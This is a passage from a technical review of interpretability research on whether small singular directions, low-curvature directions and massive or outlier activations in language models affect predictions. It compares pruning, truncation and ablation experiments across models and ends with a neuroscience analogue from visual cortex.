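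The researchers reproduced this behavior in a two-layer transformer trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence contained a trigger token, followed half the time by a target specific to that sequence and half the time by a generic token shared by all sequences. The model had to look back through the sequence to predict the target, but it could predict the generic token from the trigger alone. The second attention layer learned to find the target, and the second MLP learned the generic token. Deleting that MLP raised the probability of the target from about 0.5 to about 0.98.

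Their analysis of the first training step suggests why the MLP, rather than the attention layer, learns to link the trigger to the generic token. The MLP gets a clear gradient for this link after a few examples, while the attention layer's value matrix needs a number of examples that grows with the vocabulary to learn it reliably.

Chen and colleagues show the connection to small singular values in an even simpler model, with one matrix and no MLP. The matrix learns to map each of two inputs to its own target, with a generic token as noise. If the noise appears 30% of the time, the fully trained matrix gives it a probability of 30%. They prove that if only the largest singular direction is kept, this probability approaches zero as training continues, so the noise is in the smaller direction. This explains how truncation can remove generic words, but the proof covers only the toy model, not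 the MLP matrices that LASER edits.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, truncation helped only when the prompt contained few worked examples. With one example, it raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% and of Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7% to 46.1%. With eight, Phi-3's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 82.3% and Llama's from 56.0% to 53.8%. This may be because eight examples already show the model what kind of answer to give, so truncation has less to correct but can still remove something useful.

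### Comparing trained matrices with random ones

A singular value can be small because training made it small. Random matrix theory helps to identify such cases, because the singular values of a large matrix of independent random numbers fall within a predictable range, described by the Marchenko–Pastur law. If the matrix has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, with $m \le n$, and its entries have standard deviation $s$, the range is

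$$s\sqrt{n}\,\left(1 \pm \sqrt{m/n}\right)$$

For a 512 by 2,048 matrix with $s = 0.02$, the range is 0.45 to 1.36. Singular values above or below this range are a sign that training has shaped the matrix. In a square matrix the lower limit is zero, so a tiny singular value is not evidence of learning.

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared weight matrices from BERT, Pythia 410M and Llama 3.1 8B with this baseline. Query matrices, which help attention heads score relevance, had many singular values above the random range. Attention output matrices had few outside it. Pythia's MLP matrices had outliers both above and below the range.

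The researchers then checked whether the outlying directions matched patterns in the data. For each singular direction, they found the most similar principal component of the activations entering the layer. In one MLP matrix of BERT, the cosine between the two exceeded 0.5 for the directions with the largest and smallest singular values and was much lower for those in between. For a random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions, the best match would have a cosine of only a little over 0.1. In Pythia, matches for the largest singular values appeared within the first 1,000 training updates, while those for the smallest appeared late in training.

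Such a match doesn't show that a small direction is useful, since the layer might have learned to shrink an unhelpful part of its input. To test this, Staats and colleagues sorted each matrix's singular directions by size into ten equal groups. They deleted one group at a time from every Pythia matrix of a given type and measured perplexity on text from books. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity a lot for every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, deleting groups of smaller directions raised it less. In the two MLP matrices, however, deleting the smallest tenth raised it more than deleting groups from the middle.

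The smallest singular values of a weight matrix can still be a sizable fraction of the largest. One side of an MLP matrix in Pythia is four times as long as the other, and a random matrix of that shape would have a smallest singular value about a third of its largest. The directions with the smallest singular values therefore still pass on a substantial signal. As in the Junk DNA hypothesis for individual weights, removing the smallest ones does not necessarily do the least harm.

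### Removal before and after fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues also tried to explain why truncation had helped in the LASER experiments but done harm in a 2022 study by Hsu and colleagues. They fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions and deleted one tenth of the singular directions from all its matrices except the embeddings, either before or after the fine-tuning. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but deleting it afterwards caused a sharp drop. Deleting the largest tenth did serious damage in both cases.

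Staats and colleagues conclude that small directions become important mainly through fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned their models before truncating them, while Sharma and colleagues tested models without additional fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues also warn that truncating a model could undo its alignment training, but they did not test this.

Removing BERT's small directions before fine-tuning lets the model compensate during training, which it can't do if they are removed afterward. The remove-first condition therefore shows that fine-tuning can work without those directions, but it doesn't rule out that the pretrained model used them. The Pythia results suggest that pretrained models do use them, since deleting the smallest tenth of the MLP directions harmed a model that had not been fine-tuned.

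The LASER edits also changed just one matrix, chosen because the change helped, and often removed 99% of its directions, whereas the tests on BERT and Pythia removed 10% of the directions from many matrices at once. Fine-tuning may explain part of the disagreement, but the changes it makes to the weights are better evidence of whether it relies on small directions.

### Small differences between likely words

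Stronger evidence that small singular directions matter comes from the unembedding, the final matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. No later layer can compensate for a change there. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) tested ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Xu replaced the part of the final activation vector along the smallest 5% of singular directions with its average, and for comparison made changes of the same length in random directions.

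The changes along the small directions moved the logits less than the random changes did. They nevertheless altered the predicted probabilities, and the loss, several times more in every model. Two ways of measuring a change in the logits explain how this is possible. If $\delta_t$ is the change in the logit of token $t$, $p_t$ is its probability and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, then

$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t<t'} (\delta_t - \delta_{t'})^2, \qquad F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t<t'} p_t\, p_{t'}\,(\delta_t - \delta_{t'})^2$$

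$D$ is the squared distance that the logits move, ignoring any shift common to all of them, and it counts every pair of tokens equally. $F$ approximates how much the predictions change when the logits move slightly, and it gives almost all its weight to pairs of likely tokens. Suppose "cup" and "glass" are equally likely and no other word is plausible. Adding 0.1 to one of their logits and subtracting 0.1 from the other gives a $D$ of 0.02 and an $F$ of 0.005. The same change to the logits of two very unlikely words would also give a $D$ of 0.02, but $F$ would be close to zero.

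A singular value reflects $D$, so it can be small when the vocabulary as a whole hardly varies along a direction. The direction still matters a lot for the choice between the few leading candidates if they differ along it. Xu found that the prediction change per unit of $D$ was within a factor of about two of the random level over most of the spectrum, but rose steeply in the last few of twenty groups.

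Results for individual texts varied widely around the average. Small directions changed the predictions more than random ones in only 47% to 68% of texts, depending on the model, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss. Large directions can have a bigger total effect because they move the logits much further. Still, truncating the unembedding by singular value raised the loss more than deleting random directions did. Choosing which directions to delete by their effect on the predictions raised it less.

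### Ranking directions by curvature

Singular values depend only on the weights, so they leave out the inputs to a matrix and the effect of its outputs on the loss. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use both of these factors to choose directions. Their method relies on K-FAC, the curvature approximation mentioned earlier. For each matrix, it requires two smaller matrices, averaged over about 20 million tokens:

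$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top]$$

Here $a$ is the input to the weight matrix and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at its output. The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ are input directions, and each eigenvalue $\mu_j$ is the average squared input along one of them. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ are output directions, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to changes along one of them. K-FAC estimates the curvature for the pair $(u_i, v_j)$ as $\lambda_i \mu_j$.

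The edit then has three steps:

1. Write the weight matrix in terms of these pairs, with coefficients $C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$.
2. Sort the pairs by $\lambda_i \mu_j$ and keep the highest ones until they hold a chosen share of the total curvature.
3. Set the coefficients of all other pairs to zero and rebuild the matrix.

If $S$ is the set of pairs kept, the result is

$$W_{\text{edited}} = \sum_{(i,j)\in S} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$$

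For example, if $G$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and $A$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, the four pairs have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first makes up 60% of the total. An edit with a 60% threshold keeps that pair and deletes the other three, however large their coefficients are.

A "small" component in this method is therefore one with low average curvature. It may contain large weights, because the ranking ignores the coefficient $C_{ij}$. Optimal Brain Damage would instead rank the pairs by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i\mu_j C_{ij}^2$. So the edit tests whether tasks depend on flat directions, not whether they depend on small singular directions.

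### Sharp for one text, flat on average

Earlier research had linked memorised examples to high curvature. A small change to the relevant weights can stop a model from reproducing a memorised passage, sharply raising the loss on that passage. Merullo and colleagues nevertheless expected memorised text to be in the directions with low curvature, because they average the curvature over many texts.

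Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, and each one depends on its own direction in weight space. Each of these directions has a curvature of 100 for its own passage and zero for the other 999, so its average curvature is 0.1. Another direction supports grammar and has a curvature of 1 for every passage, so its average is 1. The grammar direction ranks ten times higher, even though each passage is 100 times more sensitive to its own direction than to the grammar direction. Deleting every direction with an average curvature below 0.5 would erase all 1,000 passages and leave the grammar intact.

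Activations in OLMo-2 7B, an open research model, fit this account. At the input to one late MLP, memorised text produced 23% more activity than ordinary text along the flattest half of the directions, while ordinary text produced 26% more than memorised text along the top tenth.

### Which abilities survive the edit

Merullo and colleagues edited the MLPs in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60% of the curvature. These MLPs, like Llama's, compute each neuron as a product of two numbers, and the edit changed the two matrices that produce those numbers. The damage to performance varied widely between tasks.

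| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Evaluating true-or-false expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% | Trivia with an article: 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% | PopQA: 80.7% to 59.8% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K: 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Repeating memorised text | 3–16% | Web passages: 99.9% to 3.4% |

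The ranges cover selected benchmarks, and some results fall outside them. On a test of multistep arithmetic, accuracy dropped from 29.2% to 11.6%, or 40% of the original score. The edited model often seemed to make mistakes in the arithmetic itself. In one word problem about sheep, it wrote the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

The curvature edit also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, so some tasks might have suffered because they are easily disrupted by any edit. The paper also tests BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that trains a mask over individual weights to make the model forget memorised passages. It raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6, but accuracy fell only to 61.0% on GSM8K and 77.9% on PopQA. An edit can therefore raise perplexity this much without causing losses as large as those from the curvature edit.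 Deleting random pairs with the same total squared size would be a stronger control.

Merullo and colleagues also measured how strongly each task's activations lay along the flattest directions, and this roughly predicted which tasks' performance would drop most. Their results don't show why arithmetic depends on those directions. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may use a precise method of calculation that few other tasks share.

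The paper's SVD comparison suggests that curvature was not essential for removing memorised text. Truncating matrices in layer 21 by singular value cut exact repetition of web passages to 3.0%, compared with 3.4% for the curvature edit. For famous quotations, which were not used to choose either method's settings, the rates were 17.5% with truncation and 16.1% with the curvature edit. Perplexity was about the same for both methods.

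The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in other models. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, 27.7% of the quotations remained after the curvature edit, compared with 39.6% after truncation. The researchers also trained an image classifier with random labels on a tenth of its images. Both edits removed most of the memorised labels, but accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with the curvature edit and only to 67.8% with truncation. The task-by-task results for OLMo-2 don't include SVD truncation, so they can't show whether small singular directions also support arithmetic and recall.

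### Do LASER's gains contradict these losses?

The two edits seem to have opposite effects on factual accuracy. Removing small singular directions with LASER improved accuracy most on rare facts, whereas removing flat directions with the curvature edit reduced it most on rare facts. After the curvature edit, accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed.

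Part of the difference comes from how the tests scored an answer. On CounterFact, GPT-J had to give the answer as its next token, so "the" was wrong even if the model would have stated the fact a few words later. Its accuracy started at only 13.1%, so an edit that suppressed generic words could raise it a lot. OLMo-2 was already giving answers in the right form and started at 78.0% on TriviaQA and 80.7% on PopQA, so an edit could raise its scores less and lower them more. The GSM8K results of Chen and colleagues follow the same pattern, with gains at low starting scores and losses at higher ones.

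Sharma and colleagues chose the edit settings that gave the most correct answers, while Merullo and colleagues chose settings that suppressed memorised passages. The two studies also used different models, layers and rankings.

Generic words can't explain LASER's gains on the true-or-false and gender tasks, because the score compared only the listed answers, which did not include words like "the". Some of these gains might come from a change in the model's bias toward one answer. Before the edit, GPT-J scored 50.2% on the true-or-false claims, about as good as guessing, and a model that nearly always picks one answer can improve when an edit weakens that bias. On the gender task, accuracy rose by 27 points but the loss worsened from 3.86 to 4.20 nats, which would be odd if truncation had simply made the correct answer more accessible.

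The two sets of results are compatible if late MLPs both promote generic words and store details of particular facts. LASER would help when a fact remains in the directions it keeps or in another layer, and the curvature edit would do harm when it deletes the part that holds the fact. A direct test would apply both edits to the same model and compare the probability of each correct answer with the probabilities of other answers of the same type. If LASER's gain on rare facts disappeared on this measure, the gain came from suppressing generic words.

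### Masks for one narrow behaviour

All these methods use one ranking for a whole matrix, or choose from a few cut-off points in it. *Beyond Components* instead searches for the singular directions behind one behaviour at a time. The search gives every direction in GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLPs a number $m_k$ between 0 and 1, which controls how much of that direction stays on. Training then adjusts these numbers to minimise

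$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_m) + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

The first term penalises differences between the full model's predictions $p$ and the masked model's predictions $p_m$. The second term pushes the masks towards zero. In most matrices, a switched-off direction takes its value from a similar prompt with a different answer.

| Behaviour | Directions kept | KL divergence (nats) | Same answer as the full model |
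|---|---|---|---|
| Naming who received a gift | 8.7% | 0.21 | 77% |
| Completing a date with a later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | 33% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 3.2% | 0.13 | 86% |

A small share of the directions was enough to reproduce the pronoun behaviour fairly well, but the masked model for dates usually gave a different year. GPT-2 small has roughly 37,000 of these directions, so even 8.7% is about 3,200. Each mask covers only one sentence pattern, and a model that has to handle ordinary text may need many more directions.

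The learned masks kept some directions with small singular values and almost removed a much larger one. In the pronoun task, a direction with a singular value of 22.07 pushed the output towards words such as "her" and "herself", but its mask was almost zero. Its activation was nearly the same for sentences about men and women, at 0.755 and 0.774. Several directions with singular values between 4 and 10 stayed almost fully on because their activations differed between the two kinds of sentence. The learned masks reproduced the model's predictions better than selecting directions by singular value or at random.

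This result depends on what replaces the direction's activation. If the activation is the same in both prompts, swapping the two values changes almost nothing, so the direction will look unnecessary even if its constant push towards "her" balances a push towards "he" elsewhere in the model. Setting the activation to zero would test this.

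## Testing the large and small parts of activations

Activations vary much more in size than the singular values of a weight matrix. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a largest activation of 2,622 and a median of 0.2 in one layer of Llama 2 7B. Such large activations are easy to find and remove, so researchers have tested them more thoroughly than small ones.

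### Large at a few tokens or at most of them

Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, a short sentence produces at most four of these among roughly 40,000 activations. They appear only in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Llama 2 13B has massive activations only at the first token, while Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, also has them at words such as "and" and "of".

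An outlier dimension has large values at most tokens, though they are usually much smaller than massive activations. Using a common definition, the same researchers found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none of them contained massive activations. In other models, an outlier dimension can also contain massive activations. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that dimension 1423 of Alibaba's large model Qwen3-235B exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also unusually large at most other tokens.

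In removal experiments, setting a massive activation to zero directly changes one or two tokens and affects other tokens only through attention, while removing an outlier dimension directly changes every token.

### How an early MLP writes a massive activation

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second layer adds the huge values to the residual stream. Later layers typically add values hundreds of times smaller to the same dimensions, so the total hardly changes until the MLP in layer 31 of 32 adds values about as large as the original ones but opposite in sign.

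Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two numbers computed from the same input, so its output can grow with the square of that input. For the tokens in question, the MLP's output on dimension $k$ is approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a trigger direction of length 1, and $\lambda_k$ is a gain that depends on the weights. The normalised input has length 64 (the square root of the model's 4,096 dimensions). If its cosine with $s$ is 0.05, then $s \cdot h$ is 3.2 and the square is about 10. If the cosine is 0.5, the square is 1,024. A token that is ten times better aligned with $s$ therefore gets an output 100 times larger. Only a few dimensions have a large gain, and they share nearly the same trigger direction, so they jump together and in fixed proportions. In Llama-7B, the super weight contributes to such a gain.

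The first token usually triggers the jump because it can attend only to itself. The attention layers therefore apply the same linear map to it in every text, and this map pushes it towards $s$. When the researchers put each vocabulary item at the start of a text, at least 98% produced massive activations in all seven models, but they rarely did so later in the text. Full stops and line breaks are in a similar situation because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

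*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same sudden jump at one layer in models of several sizes and families. After that layer, the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the prompt.

Multiplying two numbers makes the jump easier but isn't essential. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained a model with only attention layers, and it still developed massive activations. These built up gradually and peaked at 637, compared with 3,818 in the standard model.

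### How normalisation helps to create an attention sink

Before each attention layer, these models apply RMSNorm, which divides a token's vector by the root mean square of its entries. Suppose the first token has entries of 2,500 and −1,500, and 4,094 others about 0.2 in size. The root mean square is about 45.6, so the two large entries become 54.9 and −32.9, while the others shrink to 0.004. At an ordinary token whose entries are all around 0.2, each would become about 1.

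The attention layer therefore receives nearly the same normalised vector whatever the first token is, and each head computes nearly the same key from it. An attention head scores a token by comparing that token's key with the current token's query. In many heads, the queries of most tokens match the first token's key better than any other, which makes the first token an attention sink.

Sinks have short value vectors, so a head that attends mostly to one adds very little to the residual stream. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that sinks and massive activations together prevent tokens from mixing too much.

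### Zero or the average

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 needs its massive activations by changing them at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in the 7B model made perplexity too large for the computer to represent and lowered average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of medium-sized activations to zero did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 texts left perplexity unchanged at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%.

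The control matches the number of activations removed but not their total squared size. Removing other activations could not match it, because all of them together have a smaller total squared size than the largest activation. Shifting the vector by the same distance in random directions would have been a fairer comparison.

Setting the large activations to zero makes the Llama 2 models' performance collapse, but setting them to their means does not. Performance therefore depends on these activations being large but not on their varying, so Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to biases.

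The largest activation in Llama 2 7B varies somewhat around its mean of 2,557. Its standard deviation is 141, which is hundreds of times the median activation. Normalisation removes most of this variation. In the example above, raising 2,500 by 141 would change the normalised entry only from 54.9 to 55.7.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested only two closely related models this way. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more, with the usual start marker at the beginning of each text. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

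| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |

A model that gave equal probability to each of Mistral's roughly 33,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 33,000. Mistral's perplexity after the removal is far worse, at 26 million, so it must be giving high probabilities to wrong tokens. GPT-2 gets worse by only 0.005 nats. OLMo-2 7B had no massive activations to remove.

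Massive activations are not indispensable in every model, though the claim that they act like constants has held up well. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. The damage tended to be worse in models where these activations rise sharply in the first layers, stay level and drop sharply at the end, but there were exceptions.

Normalisation may explain the collapses, as it may for the super weight. In the normalisation example, deleting the two large entries would raise all the others from about 0.004 to about 1. The next layer would then receive an ordinary word instead of the constant it had always received, and the sink would probably disappear.

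### Models trained without massive activations

Even if a trained model can't work without a component, a new model with the same architecture might learn the task without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. Their sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
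|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each layer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A squashing function (DynamicTanh) in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention with a learned gate on each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Standard, but with no training on the first 1,024 positions of each text | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Extra normalisation removed most of the size of the massive activations but left the attention sinks in place. Training only on later positions produced far fewer sinks but made the activation ten times larger. Massive activations and sinks can therefore each exist largely without the other, and perplexity hardly changed in any of these cases. A gate lets an attention head reduce its output depending on the current token, so a model with a gate no longer needs a sink for that purpose.

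Qiu and colleagues agree that large activations rarely matter for their own content, but their experiments suggest that training suffers without something to serve the same function, which they call rescaling. A layer can scale all the other entries up or down by changing one outlier before normalisation. Suppose a vector has 4,095 entries of size 1 and one outlier of 64. The root mean square is 1.41, so normalisation turns each ordinary entry into 0.71. If an earlier layer raises the outlier to 128, the ordinary entries fall to 0.45.

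The outlier itself then has to contribute little to the next layer. After dividing, RMSNorm multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, which is close to 1 for most dimensions. In one of Qiu and colleagues' models, the weight for the main outlier dimension went as low as 0.004. At that weight, the outlier of 64 in the example would enter the next layer as 0.18, while still having a strong effect on the other dimensions.

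They ran their removal tests while training 2-billion-parameter models. Capping activations at 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006 nats, and capping them at 100 or below made training fail. In models with gated attention, which have mainly outlier dimensions left, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003 nats. Also adding a small gate after each normalisation step to these models reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and lowered the loss by 0.006 nats. So a model doesn't need the outliers if it has another way to rescale its activations.

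The two groups got different results with DynamicTanh, which squashes each entry separately, so one large entry can't shrink the others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that it made no difference to perplexity, while Qiu and colleagues found that it raised the loss by 0.259 nats, or about 30% in perplexity. The learning rate may be part of the reason. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model with a learning rate about 14 times the other group's, and their original DynamicTanh model only trained successfully when they cut the rate to about an eighth. Perhaps the function works well enough at low learning rates but prevents a model from benefiting from higher ones. In a 1-billion-parameter model, Owen and colleagues found that DynamicTanh slightly lowered average accuracy, from 50.3% to 49.9%.

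### Large dimensions that do carry content

Outlier dimensions in the last layer differ from those in earlier layers because no later attention layer can use them to create a sink. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for last-layer dimensions whose median activation was among the largest 1% of all activations. Eight models had between 4 and 38 of these, out of 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions. They then measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly in 50,000 passages, and ran nearly all the conditions of a full removal experiment, which is unusual in this field.

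| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Without them | With only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |

Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and keeping only random dimensions gave an accuracy below 0.1%. So in the first three models, the large dimensions matter much more than others, but they are far from enough to do the task on their own.

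The outlier dimensions make common words more likely. With only these dimensions, Pythia predicted 195 different tokens, most often "the". Without them it predicted 11,116, compared with 7,504 when intact. The 36 outlier dimensions added about as much to the logits of common words as the other 5,084 dimensions did together.

The outlier dimensions favoured common words even when a common word was wrong. When Pythia predicted "States", correctly or incorrectly, they added about 5 to the logit for "the", which multiplies its odds by roughly 150. The model predicted "States" because the other dimensions favoured it even more. Macocco and colleagues therefore describe the outlier dimensions as a nearly constant push towards frequent words, which the rest of the network has to overcome when a less frequent word fits the context.

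"The" and "a" make up 7.5% of the correct answers in the test passages, so a tendency to predict them is useful. But this tendency reflects English text in general, and the outlier dimensions add little information about the specific passage. Replacing these dimensions with their averages would probably preserve most of the effect, although the main experiments only set them to zero. Five of the eight models showed this pattern. In Gemma and OPT, the outlier dimensions contributed almost nothing to the logits. In StableLM 12B, removing them lowered performance by 19 percentage points but did not reveal a preference for common words.

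Other large dimensions respond to the subject of a text. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) set one dimension at a time to zero throughout Qwen3-8B and tested the model on 57 school and university subjects. Removing the most damaging dimension for each subject lowered average accuracy from 73.3% to 22.0%, while removing the hundredth most damaging lowered it by only 1.3 points. They picked the dimensions and measured the damage on the same 50 questions per subject, so small drops like the second could be due to chance, but the 51-point drop is too large for that.

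The questions have four options, so 22.0% is slightly worse than guessing. A model that had lost only some knowledge of biology would still do better than that, so the removal probably broke something the network needs to work. The same dimension can hold both a constant that the network needs and a signal about the topic. In Gemma 2 2B, dimension 334 reached 2,048 at the start marker of a biology question, which makes it a massive activation. Later in the question, at words such as "biology" and "respiration", it was between 130 and 147. Setting the whole dimension to zero removes both the constant and the topic signal.

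Roh and colleagues also used large dimensions to steer the models towards a subject. They computed a vector for each subject from the difference between two sets of average activations and added it while the model was answering. Adding it only in the dimensions with the largest average activations gave better accuracy than adding it in all dimensions for 34 of the 57 subjects. If a coin toss decided the better method for each subject, large dimensions would win on 34 or more subjects about 9% of the time. Steering fewer dimensions also changes the activations less, which may account for some of the benefit. These results are some evidence that large dimensions carry subject information, but they don't show that large dimensions carry more of it than the rest.

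Large values inside attention layers may be more informative. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues) found large values concentrated in queries and keys, but not in value vectors, and reports that models depend on these large values to use knowledge supplied in the prompt.

### Keeping only the high-variance directions

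All of these experiments remove something large. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) instead kept the principal components with the most variance and discarded the rest, using the residual stream at blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2 small's 12 blocks.

| Directions kept (of 768) | Share of variance kept | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 100% | 47 | 0 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.13 |
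| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.41 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.29 |

Removing the 512 directions with the least variance triples the perplexity, even though they hold only about a thousandth of the total variance. This is good evidence that GPT-2 needs many low-variance directions. The evaluation used only 16 short samples, but sampling error is unlikely to explain differences this large. Removing the directions at six blocks does raise perplexity more than removing them at one would, because each later block works on activations that earlier projections have already altered.

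Massive activations probably explain much of the gap between variance and performance. Suppose that in a passage of 256 tokens, one dimension has the value 3,000 at the first token and zero at all the others. The variance of that dimension is about 35,000. If the remaining 767 dimensions each have a variance of 1, that dimension holds 98% of the total. Keeping only that dimension would preserve 98% of the variance but make the other 255 tokens identical. So 95% of the variance in a model's activations may mostly reflect the difference between first tokens and the rest.

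Salfati's own explanation is less convincing. It defines the importance of a direction as

$$\text{importance} = \text{variance} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

and reports that sensitivity, measured by adding a little noise along each direction, is roughly the same for all 768. Salfati concludes that importance is spread broadly. But multiplying every variance by the same number leaves their shares unchanged. If eight directions have 95% of the variance, they would also have 95% of the importance by this formula, and keeping them should preserve most of the model's performance. The table shows that it doesn't.

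The formula could fail for more than one reason. Adding a small amount of noise measures how the model responds to small changes, but the projection is a large change that removes most of what distinguishes one ordinary token from another. Averaging over tokens also obscures the fact that a direction can vary greatly at one position and hardly at all elsewhere. Sensitivity may also not be uniform in other models. Thrash and colleagues' pruning results, described earlier, improved when they accounted for differences in sensitivity.

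A second piece of evidence comes from Mistral 7B. Salfati used canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions in two sets of activations that correlate as strongly as possible, to identify the 128 directions at block 15 that best predicted the output of block 31. Salfati reports that these overlapped by 4% with the 128 directions of highest variance. Two random sets of 128 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 3% on average (128 divided by 4,096). The result suggests that variance and predictive value are unrelated in this model, but it isn't evidence that the predictive directions are especially small.

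Even the lack of a relationship is uncertain. With only 8,192 tokens of calibration data and 4,096 dimensions on each side, the analysis can produce strong correlations by chance. Salfati used a standard correction that limits this problem, but if many of the selected directions still reflected chance, they would also overlap with the high-variance directions at about the chance rate.

The projection test also has no condition that removes the top directions and keeps everything else, so the table shows that eight large directions aren't sufficient, but not whether they are necessary. Owen and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment is close to that test, because massive activations are likely to dominate the top principal components. Setting the massive activations to zero raised the loss by only 0.005 nats. The two experiments suggest that GPT-2's largest activations are neither sufficient nor particularly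 necessary, and that its predictions depend on many smaller ones. This can't be assumed for Mistral or Llama 2, whose performance collapses without their massive activations.

### Small signals in the human visual cortex

Running the same text through a neural network twice normally gives the same activations, so even tiny differences between tokens come from the input. Brain recordings are noisy, and a direction with little variance may contain only noise. Neuroscientists therefore have to show that the small directions contain a signal before they can ask what it does.

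Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Scale-Free Representations in Human Visual Cortex*, did this with brain scans of people who had each seen about 10,000 photographs, most of them more than once. Suppose the brain's response along some direction is $s + n_1$ the first time a person sees a photograph and $s + n_2$ the second time, where $s$ depends on the photograph and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are noise. The variance of a single response includes both signal and noise. If the noise is independent each time, though, the covariance between the two responses is

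$$\mathrm{Cov}(s + n_1,\; s + n_2) = \mathrm{Var}(s)$$

If the signal has a variance of 0.01 and the noise has a variance of 1, ordinary principal component analysis would report a variance of 1.01, almost the same as for pure noise. The covariance would be 0.01.

Finding the directions and measuring their covariance on the same photographs would still produce false positives, because a search through thousands of directions will find some that agree by chance. The researchers guarded against this in several steps:

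1. They used one set of photographs to find directions along which repeated responses agreed.
2. They measured the covariance along those directions on photographs they had held back. Without a real signal, this comes out at zero on average, sometimes positive and sometimes negative.
3. They averaged the results over groups of directions with similar rank.
4. They shuffled the labels of the held-back photographs 5,000 times and repeated the measurement, to see how large a result chance could produce.

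The third step makes very small signals detectable. In the example, the standard error of the covariance over 10,000 photographs is about 0.01, as large as the signal. Averaging over 100 similar directions with independent noise reduces the standard error to about 0.001, so the signal becomes clear even though no single direction shows it reliably.

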